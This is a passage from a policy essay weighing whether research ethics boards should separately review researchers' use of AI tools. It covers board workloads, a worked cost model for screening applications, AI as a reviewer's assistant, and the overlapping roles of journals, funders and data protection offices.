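Even a question that protects participants can be unfair if boards ask it only of researchers who use AI. Storing a spreadsheet in the cloud also sends names to a company. A graduate student who codes interviews can misread N17 or gossip about her, and so can a typist. Boards have long asked about recorders, storage and translators without anyone thinking they needed a special policy on translators.

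Universities do single out some technologies for review. SACHRP gives the examples of radiation safety committees, and of biosafety committees for work with genetically engineered material. These technologies have hazards of their own that only specialists can judge. An AI system that only transcribes, on terms that forbid any other use of the recordings, poses no such hazard beyond those of a typing service. The case for singling out AI is stronger when it conducts interviews. A board can tell roughly what a human interviewer will ask from a list of questions, but the list is poor evidence of what a program that composes its own questions will say, so the board may reasonably want to see test conversations.

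Mentioning AI also helps researchers answer accurately. If a form asks whether anyone outside the research team will receive the recordings, a researcher who uploads them to a chatbot but thinks of it as a tool, like a calculator, will honestly answer no. The form could ask instead: "Will any person, company or online service outside the team receive recordings or transcripts, and may they use them for anything else? Include typists, translators, cloud storage and AI tools." A researcher who runs a model on her own laptop would answer no, and one who keeps transcripts in a cloud spreadsheet would answer yes.

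With that wording, AI counts as one more recipient of the participants' answers. If the nursing researcher hired a student to sort the answers, her board would want to know that the student had promised to keep them confidential. The board can expect the same promise from an AI company.

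## How much extra work boards can take on

Even one well-worded question about who will receive the recordings takes time to read and follow up, and on many boards the person doing that is a volunteer with another job. Reviewing a transcription program leaves a board less time for drug trials, so the case for reviewing AI tools depends partly on how many hours boards have to spare.

### Members, hours and waiting times

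The Health Research Authority, a public body, runs the approval of health and social care research in Britain. Its committees have nearly 900 members. According to the authority's *Performance report* (2026), they gave opinions on 3,607 new projects in 2025–26 and reviewed more than 6,000 substantial amendments to existing ones.

The Health Research Authority's *Overview* estimates that volunteers contribute more than 77,000 hours a year to the authority, equal to the work of 46 full-time staff. Most of these volunteers are committee members, but they also include public advisers and a group that advises on confidential patient information. If committee members did nearly all of the work, each would give about 85 hours a year, or two working weeks.

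A single study takes up many hours of that time. The Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25* puts the unpaid work of committee members in England at more than 75,000 hours in 2024. That year, 3,869 studies across the UK received a final opinion, according to the Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). Even if the English committees had handled all of them, members would together have spent an average of more than 19 hours on each study, including any time spent on amendments.

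British committees aren't obviously overloaded. The number of studies they gave an opinion on fell from 5,276 in 2018 to 3,869 in 2024, then rose to 3,990 in 2025. The Health Research Authority attributes the fall partly to a shift from small studies to large ones at many sites. The median review in 2025 took 28 days for non-commercial research and 29 for commercial research, a little faster than in 2018. But the authority's chief executive names AI and the rising volume and complexity of applications as challenges, and its performance report lists staff burnout as a risk.

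The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 2,300 US boards at some 1,800 organisations, most of them universities, in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, cite a 2023 report by the main American accreditor of research protection programmes, in which annual board budgets ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million. A leading academic centre told them that its board cost around $4.5 million in 2024.

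Waiting times vary too. Indiana University compares its review times with the accreditor's 2022 medians, which were 42 days for a new study that needed a full board meeting, 18 for expedited review and 10 for an exemption. At Mount Sinai, a medical centre in New York, the medians in early 2025 were 71 days for full review and 47 for expedited review, according to its *Q1 January to March 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025).

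At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, a smaller university, only 2% of reviews in the 2025 fiscal year went to the full board, while 61% were exemptions and 27% were expedited, according to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Exempt and expedited reviews took 12 business days on average, and applications rose by 10%. Ten minutes of questions about AI would add little to the review of a drug trial that takes 19 hours of members' time. But it would add a third to the work on an exempt survey that one person clears in half an hour, and most of this board's reviews are exemptions.

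Universities can buy more capacity from independent boards, which belong to no research institution and charge for their reviews. In 2012 these boards reviewed 25% of the research on experimental drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and by 2021 they reviewed 48%. Some policymakers worry that independent boards will review studies less carefully because they earn more by reviewing more of them. In 2009 GAO reported that one of three independent boards it tested had approved a study of a medical device that GAO's investigators had made up.

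Spending more hours on review may not protect participants better. GAO found that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had assessed how well boards protect participants, partly because no one had a valid way to measure it. Refusals are a poor guide, since only 4% of reviews of drug trials in Britain ended in an unfavourable opinion in 2025–26, and a committee may do more good by asking for changes. A university that spends another 300 hours a year on AI questions will therefore struggle to learn whether participants are any safer.

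### Federal support in the US since 2025

GAO wanted the health department to find ways to measure boards' effectiveness, and the department agreed. OHRP asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, to advise on GAO's report. The committee approved a recommendation in October 2023 (SACHRP 2023) but no longer existed by April 2025.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) told clients about the committee's end in April 2025 and listed guidance on AI among the committee's recent work. Boards thus lost the federal body that had written most directly for them about AI. In September 2026, OHRP's main web page, *Office for Human Research Protections*, still described the committee as an adviser to the department, so the page is probably out of date.

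OHRP shrank at the same time. Its director, Molly Klote, learned in April 2025, six months into the job, that she would lose it, and she left in July. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule. Four organisations that work on research oversight, AEREO, PRIM&R, CARE-Q and the accreditor AAHRPP, urged the government to protect and restore the office (*The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)*, 2025). *Rising Above Fear, Rutgers HRPP Trainer Rallies for OHRP* (Defino, 2025) describes a board's training manager who rallied support for the office on LinkedIn.

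The office had only 10 employees by about mid-2026, according to PureSource News, but that digest is unsigned, so the number needs some caution. Advisers had recommended at least 42 when the office opened in 2000. According to the same digest, nobody had led the office's policy, compliance or education divisions for about a year. The office is still working, and OHRP's *April/May Newsletter* (2026) announced training for new audiences.

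A university board can approve studies without any of this. Federal supervision was already light, and GAO found that OHRP aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. But boards no longer have an office with enough staff to answer a common question for all of them. If 1,800 organisations each spend 40 hours deciding what to ask about transcription programs, that takes 72,000 hours in total, nearly as many as British volunteers give in a year.

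Britain is trying to answer such questions centrally. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the Health Research Authority promises to clarify by 2028 what it expects when researchers use AI for supporting tasks, which may include writing protocols, translating materials for participants, helping with consent and summarising results. It will also set expectations for synthetic data. AI could change considerably before then, but central guidance will save each committee from devising its own.

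### What members know about AI

The published evidence on members' expertise is limited and fairly old. Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, screened 657 articles from 2016 to 2021 and kept 28, all published before ChatGPT. These articles often described boards as lacking the knowledge and tools to assess AI research. The review summarized what others had written about boards and did not test members.

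The World Health Organization reached much the same view in 2026, saying that committees may lack technical expertise, training, and money to consult specialists. Committees at universities that invest heavily in AI are better placed to review AI studies than government committees that rarely see one. Computer scientists and technology companies new to health research may also describe their work in ways a committee can't easily follow. Even an expert volunteer may not have time to read an application properly, and review can then become box-ticking.

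British members must complete induction and equality training. They are expected but not required to do further training, and auditors stopped checking in April 2026 whether they do it, according to the Health Research Authority's *HRA and Devolved Administrations Accreditation Scheme Report*. Members also no longer have to attend a set number of meetings. These changes should make it easier to recruit busy people, including some who know about AI. They also mean that if the authority offers a course on AI, it can't be sure that any particular committee has taken it.

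Boards' lack of expertise matters more for some questions than for others. Any careful member can read a contract and see whether a transcription company may keep a nurse's recording. Judging whether an AI interviewer will respond safely to a nurse who mentions suicide requires someone who has tested such systems, and preferably a clinician too. The lack of expertise is therefore a good reason not to make boards judge the quality of every tool, but a weak reason not to have them ask where the data go.

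WHO says committees examine research too early to catch some risks of AI research, which appear only when the work is well under way. Researchers may find a new use for a large dataset years after approval, or discover a bias only when they see results. Committees are supposed to look again during a study, but many neglect this because they lack resources. Any system that checks only the first application will also miss the researcher who transcribes ten interviews by hand and then switches to a transcription program.

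WHO's expert group concluded that a wider mandate for committees "may overwhelm a well established and carefully calibrated oversight process". It wants committees to have more money, staff and training, and suggests that countries with little AI research could set up one specialised national or regional committee. That idea suits research that develops or tests AI much better than research that uses AI as an instrument, because a national committee for AI instruments would soon receive nearly every study in the country.

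### What it would cost one board

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a university board has 15 members and receives 1,200 applications a year, of which 840 use AI somewhere. If reviewing the AI takes an extra hour and a half of members' time for each of these 840, that adds 1,260 hours a year, or 84 per member, which is about as much as a British volunteer gives in total.

If someone instead spent ten minutes checking each of the 840 applications and sent only the doubtful ones for the longer review, the checks would take 140 hours. If 126 were doubtful, their longer reviews would take another 189 hours, for a total of 329 hours, or about 22 per member.

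The quick check saves time but can misjudge applications. Suppose 100 of the 840 applications need close review and the check catches 80. The other 20 go through without it, perhaps including one from a researcher who plans to paste identifiable interviews into a personal chatbot account. The check also flags 46 harmless studies. Reviewing those takes 69 hours of members' time and delays the researchers.

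The table varies these assumptions. In the fourth row, a more cautious check flags 300 applications and catches 95 of the 100. In the last row, all 1,200 applications use AI and the proportions stay the same.

| Approach | Sent for longer review | Hours a year | Hours per member | Risky studies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer review of all 840 | 840 | 1,260 | 84 | 0 |
| 10-minute check | 126 | 329 | 22 | 20 |
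| 30-minute check, no more accurate | 126 | 609 | 41 | 20 |
| 10-minute check, more cautious | 300 | 590 | 39 | 5 |
| 10-minute check, all 1,200 use AI | 180 | 470 | 31 | 29 |

The length of the quick check matters a great deal because someone has to do it for every study. If a board receives N applications that use AI, a check takes c hours, a longer review takes r hours, and the check flags a share f of applications, the total time is N × (c + f × r) hours. Giving every application the longer review takes N × r hours. The quick check therefore saves time as long as f is less than 1 − c/r, which here is about 89%, or about 747 of the 840 applications. If the check grew into a 45-minute questionnaire, it would stop saving time once the board flagged half of them.

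The cautious check adds a substantial but not unreasonable amount of work. It takes 261 hours more than the ordinary one and catches 15 more risky studies, or about 17 hours per additional study. That time might be well spent if the 15 studies use AI to interview psychiatric patients, but it would be poorly spent if they use transcripts of conversations about parking.

The zero in the first row is also too optimistic, because it depends on members still reading everything carefully after taking on 84 extra hours. If they skimmed and noticed only 80 of the 100 problems, the board would spend nearly four times as long as with the quick check and catch no more problems. WHO's worry about box-ticking suggests this could easily happen.

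These figures don't include changes made during a study. If half of the 840 researchers switch tools once and send in an amendment, reviewing each one for ten minutes adds 70 hours. Requiring an amendment for every new version of a chatbot could take more time than the first check.

### Ways of sorting, and how they fail

Boards already sort studies by risk. England's committees have a lighter process called proportionate review. It took 21 days on average for 790 applications in the year to March 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report now published for RECs in England*. A board could include AI in the same scheme by assigning each use to a risk tier, similar to the European law that WHO describes.

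Tiers are hard to assign because a tool's risk depends on how it is used. The same transcription program is harmless for interviews about library opening hours but risky for interviews about a hidden medication error, so giving the program a single tier would misclassify one of these studies. If boards assign tiers by use instead, someone has to understand each study before choosing its tier, which makes the quick check longer. WHO suggests that committees could ask for an independently produced risk assessment. This would suit a company testing a diagnostic system, but for a study of forty interviews, the assessment might cost more than the research.

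A list of approved tools avoids much of that work. If 600 of the 840 researchers use a tool on the university's list, and confirming each one takes a minute, the board spends 10 hours on them instead of 100. But using a listed tool can still break a promise in a consent form, and the tool can gain new features after approval. A researcher who ticks "ChatGPT" may also mean her personal account rather than the university's, so the board's form should ask which account she will use.

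Decision trees ask the researcher a few questions and tell her whether she needs review. The Health Research Authority plans to update its online tool for deciding whether a study is research, so that developers can see when work on AI counts. It will test the new version with users, pilot it and keep assessing whether it works. Continued assessment matters because a tree works only if researchers answer honestly and accurately. A researcher who regards a language model as an everyday tool may answer no to "Does your study use AI?" and never reach the next question.

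Boards could also give standing approval to common uses of AI. For example, a board might decide once that researchers may transcribe interviews with adults through the university's licensed service if the consent form mentions it and they check quotations against the recording. In the US, the board would still have to approve any study that isn't exempt, but members would not have to reconsider transcription each time. Standing approval lets some unusual studies through, such as one with six nurses from a tribal clinic, whose nation may also need to agree. It can also become outdated, so it should include a review date and list the kinds of study it does not cover.

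Finally, staff can do the first check. In the worked example, this would take one administrator about three and a half weeks a year and leave the members with 189 hours between them, or 13 each. There is a small precedent in England, where the two-person Generic Review Committee reviewed almost 200 submissions of recruitment materials in 2023–24 so that the full committees did not have to.

An administrator who takes the blame for missed problems may flag too many applications, and at 400 flagged applications the members would be back to 600 hours of longer reviews. One whose manager watches only waiting times, which are the figures that universities and regulators publish, may flag too few. In the US, staff who aren't experienced board members can sort studies that need expedited review but can't approve them.

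England has "seasonal" committees, whose members volunteer for extra meetings at busy times, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report*. These help when applications bunch together in spring, but they wouldn't help much with a permanent increase, because the extra hours come from the same volunteers.

All these methods can miss risky studies without anyone noticing. A board can look for missed studies by giving the longer review to a random sample of the applications that passed the check. In the worked example, 714 applications pass and 20 of them are risky. A 5% sample would add 36 reviews, or 54 hours, and find one risky study on average. In about one year out of three it would find none, and the board might wrongly conclude that its check missed nothing. Several boards using the same check could learn much more by pooling their samples, which is a good reason for them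 to agree on the check's questions.

### AI as the board's assistant

AI could do some of this sorting. WHO says it could help committees read long protocols faster, make more consistent decisions and give members more time to learn. WHO suspects that some members already paste applications into commercial chatbots.

Hosseini and colleagues describe a proposal by Mann and colleagues to adapt language models to a board's documents, policies and past decisions. Such a system could check that an application is complete, point out possible ethical problems, draft a preliminary review and compare it with earlier decisions. People would audit the system and make the final decisions. Checking for completeness is an ideal task for the system because spotting a missing consent form requires no moral judgment and can save weeks of correspondence.

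Tests of chatbots on ethics review have not been very informative so far. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ten cases to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google's Bard. The chatbots suggested improvements and recognised conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but their assessments of risk were incomplete or inconsistent. None could reliably handle the rules on how many members must attend a meeting. Hosseini and colleagues note that nobody scored the quality of the answers. WHO cites work by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan with four models, which did well on consent and poorly on placebos and risks to participants.

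Today's models are far stronger, so these results don't show what a board could get from one now. But in January 2026, Hosseini and colleagues knew of no published study that had validated the custom chatbots sold or shared as reviewers' assistants. A board can run its own test with fairly little work. It could give a program last year's 840 applications and count how many known problems and how many harmless studies it flags. If the program caught 95 of the 100 problems and flagged 300 applications, members would get the benefits of the cautious check without the 140 hours of reading.

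Consistency with past decisions is valuable when those decisions were right, but a program that learns from a board's files will repeat the board's mistakes. If the board has spent years demanding signed consent forms from anthropologists, the program will require them too. It could also make it harder to narrow the board's scope, because each unnecessary demand would become a precedent.

Confidentiality is a more immediate worry. Hosseini and colleagues note that applications often contain details researchers leave out of their articles to protect participants, such as the name of a tribal community or an institution. An application for the nursing study might name the hospital, and a board member who pasted it into a personal chatbot account would create the risk that the board wants researchers to avoid. WHO adds that commercial trials contain company secrets. A model on the university's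 own servers would solve most of this, though Hosseini and colleagues warn that the cost of equipment and skilled staff could cancel out the savings.

Reviewers may also stop thinking for themselves. If a program reports no concerns, a volunteer with nine more applications to read that evening may simply agree. Boards could have members write down their own views before opening the program's report, at least for studies above minimal risk. This saves less time, but it gives the board two independent opinions. Hosseini and colleagues insist that a human must always make the final decision, because ethical review involves value judgments. That requirement is sound, but it does little good if the person approves whatever the program recommends.

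### Applications that AI wrote

Researchers can also use AI to write their applications. One tool, the IRB Draft Generator, reportedly takes a short study description, a hypothesis, the criteria for choosing participants and the type of design, then searches the medical literature and produces a draft protocol. AI may write consent forms that are easier to read than those researchers write, which would benefit participants.

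Many AI tools that offer help with ethics submissions are poor. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues of 42 such applications, all built on ChatGPT. Only four had any training for the task, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what a board does, which research it usually reviews and what consent requires. A researcher who relied on one of the others might submit a polished application with important information missing, and the board would have to ask for it.

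Errors in a protocol are harder to spot than gaps. A program might misstate a drug's dose, or rely on abstracts because it can't open the full articles. Reviewers can't check every reference, so the researcher has to catch such mistakes.

AI could also increase the number of applications by making them easier to write, and reviewing the extra applications could take more time than checking AI tools. If an ordinary application in the worked example takes three hours of members' time, a 10% rise would mean 120 more applications and 360 more hours, which exceeds the 329 hours for the quick check and the longer reviews together. There is little sign of this effect so far. Applications at Colorado Springs did rise by 10%, but the university doesn't say why, and the number of British studies receiving an opinion grew by only 3% in 2025.

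WHO raises the possibility that researchers will use AI to "game" review by avoiding phrases that worry committees. People have always done this, but it used to require experience of a particular board. Now a newcomer could ask a chatbot to rewrite a plan until it sounds like minimal risk. Reviewers can also infer less from good prose than they once could. A muddled application could be a warning that the researcher hadn't thought about her participants, but a chatbot can make the writing clear even if she still hasn't. A reviewer with doubts can phone the researcher and ask what she would do if a nurse broke down during an interview. Boards won't have time for such calls if they spend their hours reviewing the use of spelling checkers and literature searches.

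## What journals, funders and data offices can check instead

Boards would have more time for such decisions if somebody else checked the use of AI for spelling and literature searches. Others already do some of this. Journals ask authors about their use of AI, some funders ask applicants, and privacy and computing staff decide which tools may receive personal data. Whether they could replace a board depends on what they can stop, when they learn about a study and which studies they never see.

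### What journals ask of authors

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE 2026). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work, and to describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors may not list a chatbot as a co-author or cite its output as a primary source. They must check its output, which can be wrong, incomplete or biased. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

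ICMJE's rules for authors who use AI don't mention ethics approval. A separate section of its recommendations, *Protection of Research Participants*, covers approval but doesn't mention AI. Under that section, researchers who study people should get approval from an independent review body and be ready to show editors the documents.

Journals therefore require authors to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for its output, and state that a board approved any research with people. The approval requirement is the same whether a researcher codes interviews with AI or by hand.

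The large publishers ask for much the same. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires a disclosure statement on submission. It also tells authors to check that an AI tool's terms keep their data confidential, and to take particular care with data that identify people. Springer wants authors to document their use of a language model in the methods section, according to *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Cambridge University Press' *Research Publishing Ethics Guidelines for Journals* says that an ethics committee should approve research involving "human participants, tissue or data", and that authors should give the committee's name, the approval number and the types of consent obtained.

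No major publisher appears to require ethics approval just because a researcher used AI as a tool. Cambridge's wording is broader than the US rules. Read literally, it covers the psychiatrist's 5,000 de-identified clinic notes, which the Common Rule does not, but it would also cover them if she read every note herself.

Elsevier's advice to check a tool's terms comes closest to protecting participants, but many authors will first read it when they are about to submit, perhaps a year after uploading their interviews to the tool.

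ICMJE's AI rules protect authors' confidentiality better than participants'. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells editors, reviewers and publishers not to upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. The rules for authors include no similar requirement about participants. An editor should not paste the nursing article into a public chatbot without the researcher's permission, but the AI rules don't require the researcher to have the nurses' permission to paste in their interviews.

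Journals protect participants from being identified by readers. ICMJE asks authors to leave out identifying details that the science doesn't need, and to get informed consent if there is any doubt that a person will stay anonymous. An editor who applied this to N17 would ask whether the cardiac ward, the year and the hidden error all have to appear in the article. A reader is far more likely to know her than anyone at an AI company is. But the editor's check can't affect what the company already holds.

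It isn't always clear where authors should report AI use. SAMA Journals' *Use of AI policy*, from South Africa, quotes an ICMJE passage that asks authors to report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from Indonesia, has the same wording and asks them to report AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. Transcription falls somewhere between collecting and analysing data, and a researcher who thinks of it as typing might not report it at all.

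### Two items on a conference checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist with their papers. Item 15 is about ethics approval and item 16 about the use of language models.

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, completed it for a study of how well ten AI models plan chemistry experiments. Two of the models also scored the written reasoning, but the scores they gave their own work didn't count. To check the scores, the authors rated 30 pieces of reasoning, and two labmates with chemistry expertise rated 60 without pay.

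AI was both the object and an instrument of the study, and the authors declared both roles under item 16. They answered "not applicable" under item 15. They did not seek formal review because they considered it unnecessary for two volunteers assessing a model's output.

The researchers were probably right that their study didn't need review, since rating a chatbot's chemistry answers carries hardly any risk. At most, a board might have asked how easily a labmate could refuse to take part. But the researchers decided for themselves whether the study needed review, which Duke, for example, doesn't allow. Referees can't easily check such decisions. NeurIPS tells even authors who have approval to leave the reviewing institution's name out of the initial submission, to keep the paper anonymous.

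The two items are not connected. The nursing researcher could truthfully report her AI program under item 16 and her board's approval under item 15, even if the board had never heard of the program. She might not have to report the program at all, because item 16 covers only language models that are an "important, original, or non-standard" part of the core methods, and typing up recordings is unlikely to qualify.

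### How often authors disclose

Between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors who submitted manuscripts to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals, two leading groups of medical journals, disclosed using AI to prepare them, according to two research letters summarised in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The true share of users is probably higher. At the JAMA Network, the most common disclosed use was correcting or refining language (68%).

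*AI in research* (2026), from the publisher Frontiers, describes AI use in research as the norm and the limits of acceptable use as unclear. If the first claim is even roughly right, most authors who use AI don't tell journals. The letters had appeared by January 2026, so they can't show whether ICMJE's new section has changed anything. But the older ICMJE wording that the South African and Indonesian journals use already called for disclosure.

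Some undisclosed AI use is harmless. An author may think it too trivial to mention that a chatbot fixed her commas, and readers lose nothing. But when a journal asks a general question about AI, authors mostly answer about their prose, and an editor can't tell from the finished article whether a person or an AI typed the interviews.

A journal could ask researchers whether any AI service received participants' data and, if so, whether participants had agreed to this. A researcher can overlook a general request to disclose AI use, but she would have to lie to hide an upload when asked this specific question. The question would also connect the AI rules to the ethics rules without making AI use a reason for board approval.

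### A standard for literature reviews

Researchers who review published evidence have built a quality control system for AI that doesn't involve an ethics board. It is based on recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). The first version, in September 2024, was a single paper. The second, in summer 2025, had three and was later updated twice, according to a presentation on the website of the US National Academies. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from the software company Nested Knowledge, dates the framework to April 2026. According to *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, RAISE contains 87 recommendations for five groups, 26 of them for teams that develop AI models.

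Four organisations that publish such reviews have endorsed its aims: Cochrane (which covers medicine), the Campbell Collaboration, JBI, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows researchers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review, and requires people to oversee it. Researchers must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally don't need to report help with spelling or grammar.

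A review's report has to include the AI tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, evidence that it works for that kind of review, its limitations, and any interest the researchers have in the company that makes it. Researchers should decide which tool to use and how when they write the protocol, the plan for the review, so that an editor who reads it can object before anyone uses the tool.

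Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, show how a team might choose a tool. The team considers the tool's purpose, the data used to train and test it, the evidence that it performs well, the team's own ability to use it, and the terms of use. The team then uses the tool, uses it with extra precautions, or rejects it. Reasons to reject a tool include having only the developer's own tests as evidence, having no way to audit the output, and terms that let the company train on uploaded material without an opt-out.

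Flemyng and Lenkewitz also distinguish two kinds of check that university forms tend to treat as one. If AI decides which studies to include in a review, the team has to test beforehand whether it performs well on that review, but if AI drafts text or suggests a research question, a person can check what it wrote. San Diego State University, by contrast, asks for a monitoring plan for every application that involves AI.

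Researchers in this field can also compare AI realistically with people, because they have measured how often people fail. According to Flemyng and colleagues, who suggest AI as a second reader, one person screening abstracts wrongly discards an estimated 13% of the relevant papers. If 50 papers out of 10,000 are relevant, one person would miss six or seven of them. If an AI program misses 10%, and the team keeps every paper that either reader picks, the team would miss fewer than one relevant paper on average (50 × 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.65), assuming the two readers' mistakes are unrelated. If both struggle with the same badly written abstracts, the team will miss more.

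Flemyng and Lenkewitz acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how well a tool must perform. If specialists who do this work all year haven't agreed on a threshold, a volunteer ethics board of physicians, lawyers and historians is unlikely to set one.

Under RAISE, researchers must check for themselves that they may upload the articles and that the tool meets copyright and data protection standards, as *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* explains. The four organisations can enforce their position only on people who want to publish with them. If a physician uses AI to search for reports of a drug's side effects before her own trial, no Cochrane editor will see the search, so her ethics board has to ask about it.

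The same approach would be harder to apply to interviews, because Cochrane's authors broadly agree on what a good review looks like, while qualitative researchers disagree about whether AI should code interviews at all. The approach would work better for labelling survey answers.

### Funders and the European guidelines

Funders learn about a study earlier than anyone else, often before the researcher has written a consent form. They can refuse to pay for it or attach conditions to the grant.

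The main European guidance for journals, funders and data offices is the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which also covers researchers and research organisations. The Commission developed it with governments and research bodies and first published it in 2024. The fourth version, published on 16 October 2026, adds advice on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and expands the advice on AI in peer review and proposal evaluation (European Commission, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research*, 2026).

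The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission describes the recommendations as "not new requirements, or separate standards for AI-assisted research", and as a translation of what people already expect of researchers. Laws and the rules of institutions and funders take precedence. A university that wants its board to review AI tools can therefore continue to do so, and the Commission isn't pressing other universities to do the same. The principles include "Confidentiality is non-negotiable", but because the guidelines aren't binding, someone else has to enforce it.

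The previous version of the European Commission's guidance, from May 2026, has more detail on personal data and gives ethics committees no task. It advises researchers not to give other people's personal data to an outside AI system unless those people have consented and the purpose is clear, though it notes that the law allows grounds other than consent. It encourages organisations to run AI tools that they govern themselves where possible. It also says funders should have applicants declare substantial use of AI in preparing a proposal and describe what AI will do in the research.

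That last request could be useful. If the nursing researcher writes in her proposal that AI will conduct all forty interviews, a reviewer who knows interview research can object while the plan is still easy to change. But she may not choose a transcription program until two years later. A funder could ask again at the end of the grant, and the May version did cover the role of AI in research "proposed and carried out", but by then the funder would have the same problem as a journal. She also may not need a grant, because forty interviews cost so little.

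The European Commission also wanted researchers to be able to disclose AI use without being penalized, and cited research suggesting that disclosing AI's help with writing can lower the score a text receives. ICMJE's warning about misconduct gives authors a reason to disclose, but they may well stay silent if they expect a small penalty for disclosing and think a large penalty for silence is unlikely.

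### Data protection, security and access

Data offices have the most direct control over where participants' words go, because they can block a tool or a contract before any data leaves the university. There are three kinds of data office, each with a different job.

IT security staff examine the tool. They can tell whether a company encrypts recordings and where it stores them, which most board members can't.

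Data protection officers check whether the law allows the use of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a contract with any company that handles such data on the university's behalf, and an impact assessment if the handling is likely to put people at high risk. A good contract gives N17 more protection than most consent forms do, because the university can enforce it against the company.

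Data access committees can control research on de-identified records, which a US board usually can't. A hospital's committee could release the psychiatrist's 5,000 notes on condition that she never uploads them to an outside service, and refuse her further data if she did. It could set the same condition for a company, which may not have an ethics board. These committees are often better placed than boards to oversee studies of existing data, but they have no say over interviews, because the researcher collects those herself.

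European law accepts grounds other than consent for using personal data, so a data protection officer could approve a contract with a transcription company even though the nurses' consent form rules it out. The law also requires researchers to tell participants who will receive their data, so an officer who read the consent form alongside the contract might notice the conflict. A security analyst would have no reason to read the form.

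Some read it anyway, as Michigan State's IT risk office did with Sun's form, but the ethics board had sent her there.

These offices also don't weigh a study's risks against its value, as a board does. A European impact assessment covers whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, but not whether the purpose is worth pursuing. Nobody in a security office asks whether a study of hospital resignations justifies an hour of painful questions. Data access committees come closer, since some may ask what a project will contribute before they release records.

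### A study that passes every other check

Critics of board review could argue that boards have nothing left to ask about AI, because journals check accuracy and honesty, funders check the plan, security staff check the tool, and data protection officers check compliance with the law.

Suppose the nursing researcher tells her funder that she will use AI, picks a program that her university licenses, gets the contract approved, and discloses everything in her methods section. Everyone she dealt with did their job properly, but she has still broken her promise to the nurses, because nobody had to compare the program with the consent form. The ethics board can make that comparison because it has both.

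These checks leave a wider gap if AI conducts the interviews. Security staff can find out where the recordings go, but not how the program will respond if a nurse becomes distressed during an interview. A journal's referees might ask to see the conversations, but only months later, too late to help the nurse.

| Body | What it can do | When it acts | What it usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
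| Journal | Reject, correct or retract an article | After the study | Unpublished work |
| Publisher of evidence reviews | Refuse to publish a review | From the protocol onwards | Literature searches for other studies |
| Funder | Withhold money or set conditions | Before the study, often before the researcher chooses her tools | Work it doesn't pay for |
| IT security or data protection office | Block a tool or a contract | Before the upload, if the researcher asks | Personal accounts, and how an AI interviewer behaves |
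| Data access committee | Refuse data or limit their use | Before the researcher gets the data | Data the researcher collects herself |
| Ethics board | Refuse, change or stop a study | Before participants join | Studies without participants |

Journals get involved late, which is a serious weakness. The journal that published the Facebook experiment expressed its concern two years after Facebook had altered the feeds, and no journal could reject the Reddit study, because the researchers decided not to publish it. The threat of rejection might deter other researchers, but only those who know the rule and expect the editor to find out about a violation.

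Much research never reaches a journal, such as student dissertations, hospitals' internal reports, and studies that researchers abandon because they find nothing. An AI company that received N17's interview keeps it for the same length of time whether or not an article is published.

Journals also rely on boards. If an editor doubts that a study followed the Declaration of Helsinki, ICMJE expects the authors to show that the review body "explicitly approved the doubtful aspects". An editor who reads that the nurses' recordings went to a consumer chatbot might well ask for such proof. If the board's form had no question about AI, the authors would have nothing to show, and the editor would have to judge alone. Board approval doesn't bind her, so she is free to do that, but she would know much less about what the nurses agreed to.

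### What boards miss

Ethics boards miss much of this too. Most of the researchers Kapania and colleagues surveyed saw no need to tell their boards about language models. In the US, boards never see the consent forms for many exempt interviews. Researchers also start using new tools after approval. A university committee had approved access to the New Zealand X-rays that later circulated worldwide.

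Ethics boards are badly placed to catch invented references and lopsided labelling errors, and a longer application form wouldn't change that. Referees, statisticians and the editors of evidence reviews should check for these instead.

Ethics boards mostly fail to catch uploads of research data to AI tools because nobody tells them, and journals, funders and data offices have the same problem. A researcher who pastes transcripts into her personal chatbot account is unlikely to have asked the security office first, and she may not tell the journal afterwards. If she has to tell someone, it may as well be the ethics board, which knows what she promised participants. The US exemptions weaken this argument, because a reviewer who sees only the privacy arrangements can check where the recordings go but may not know what participants have read. Asking for one more page, the consent form, would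 solve that.

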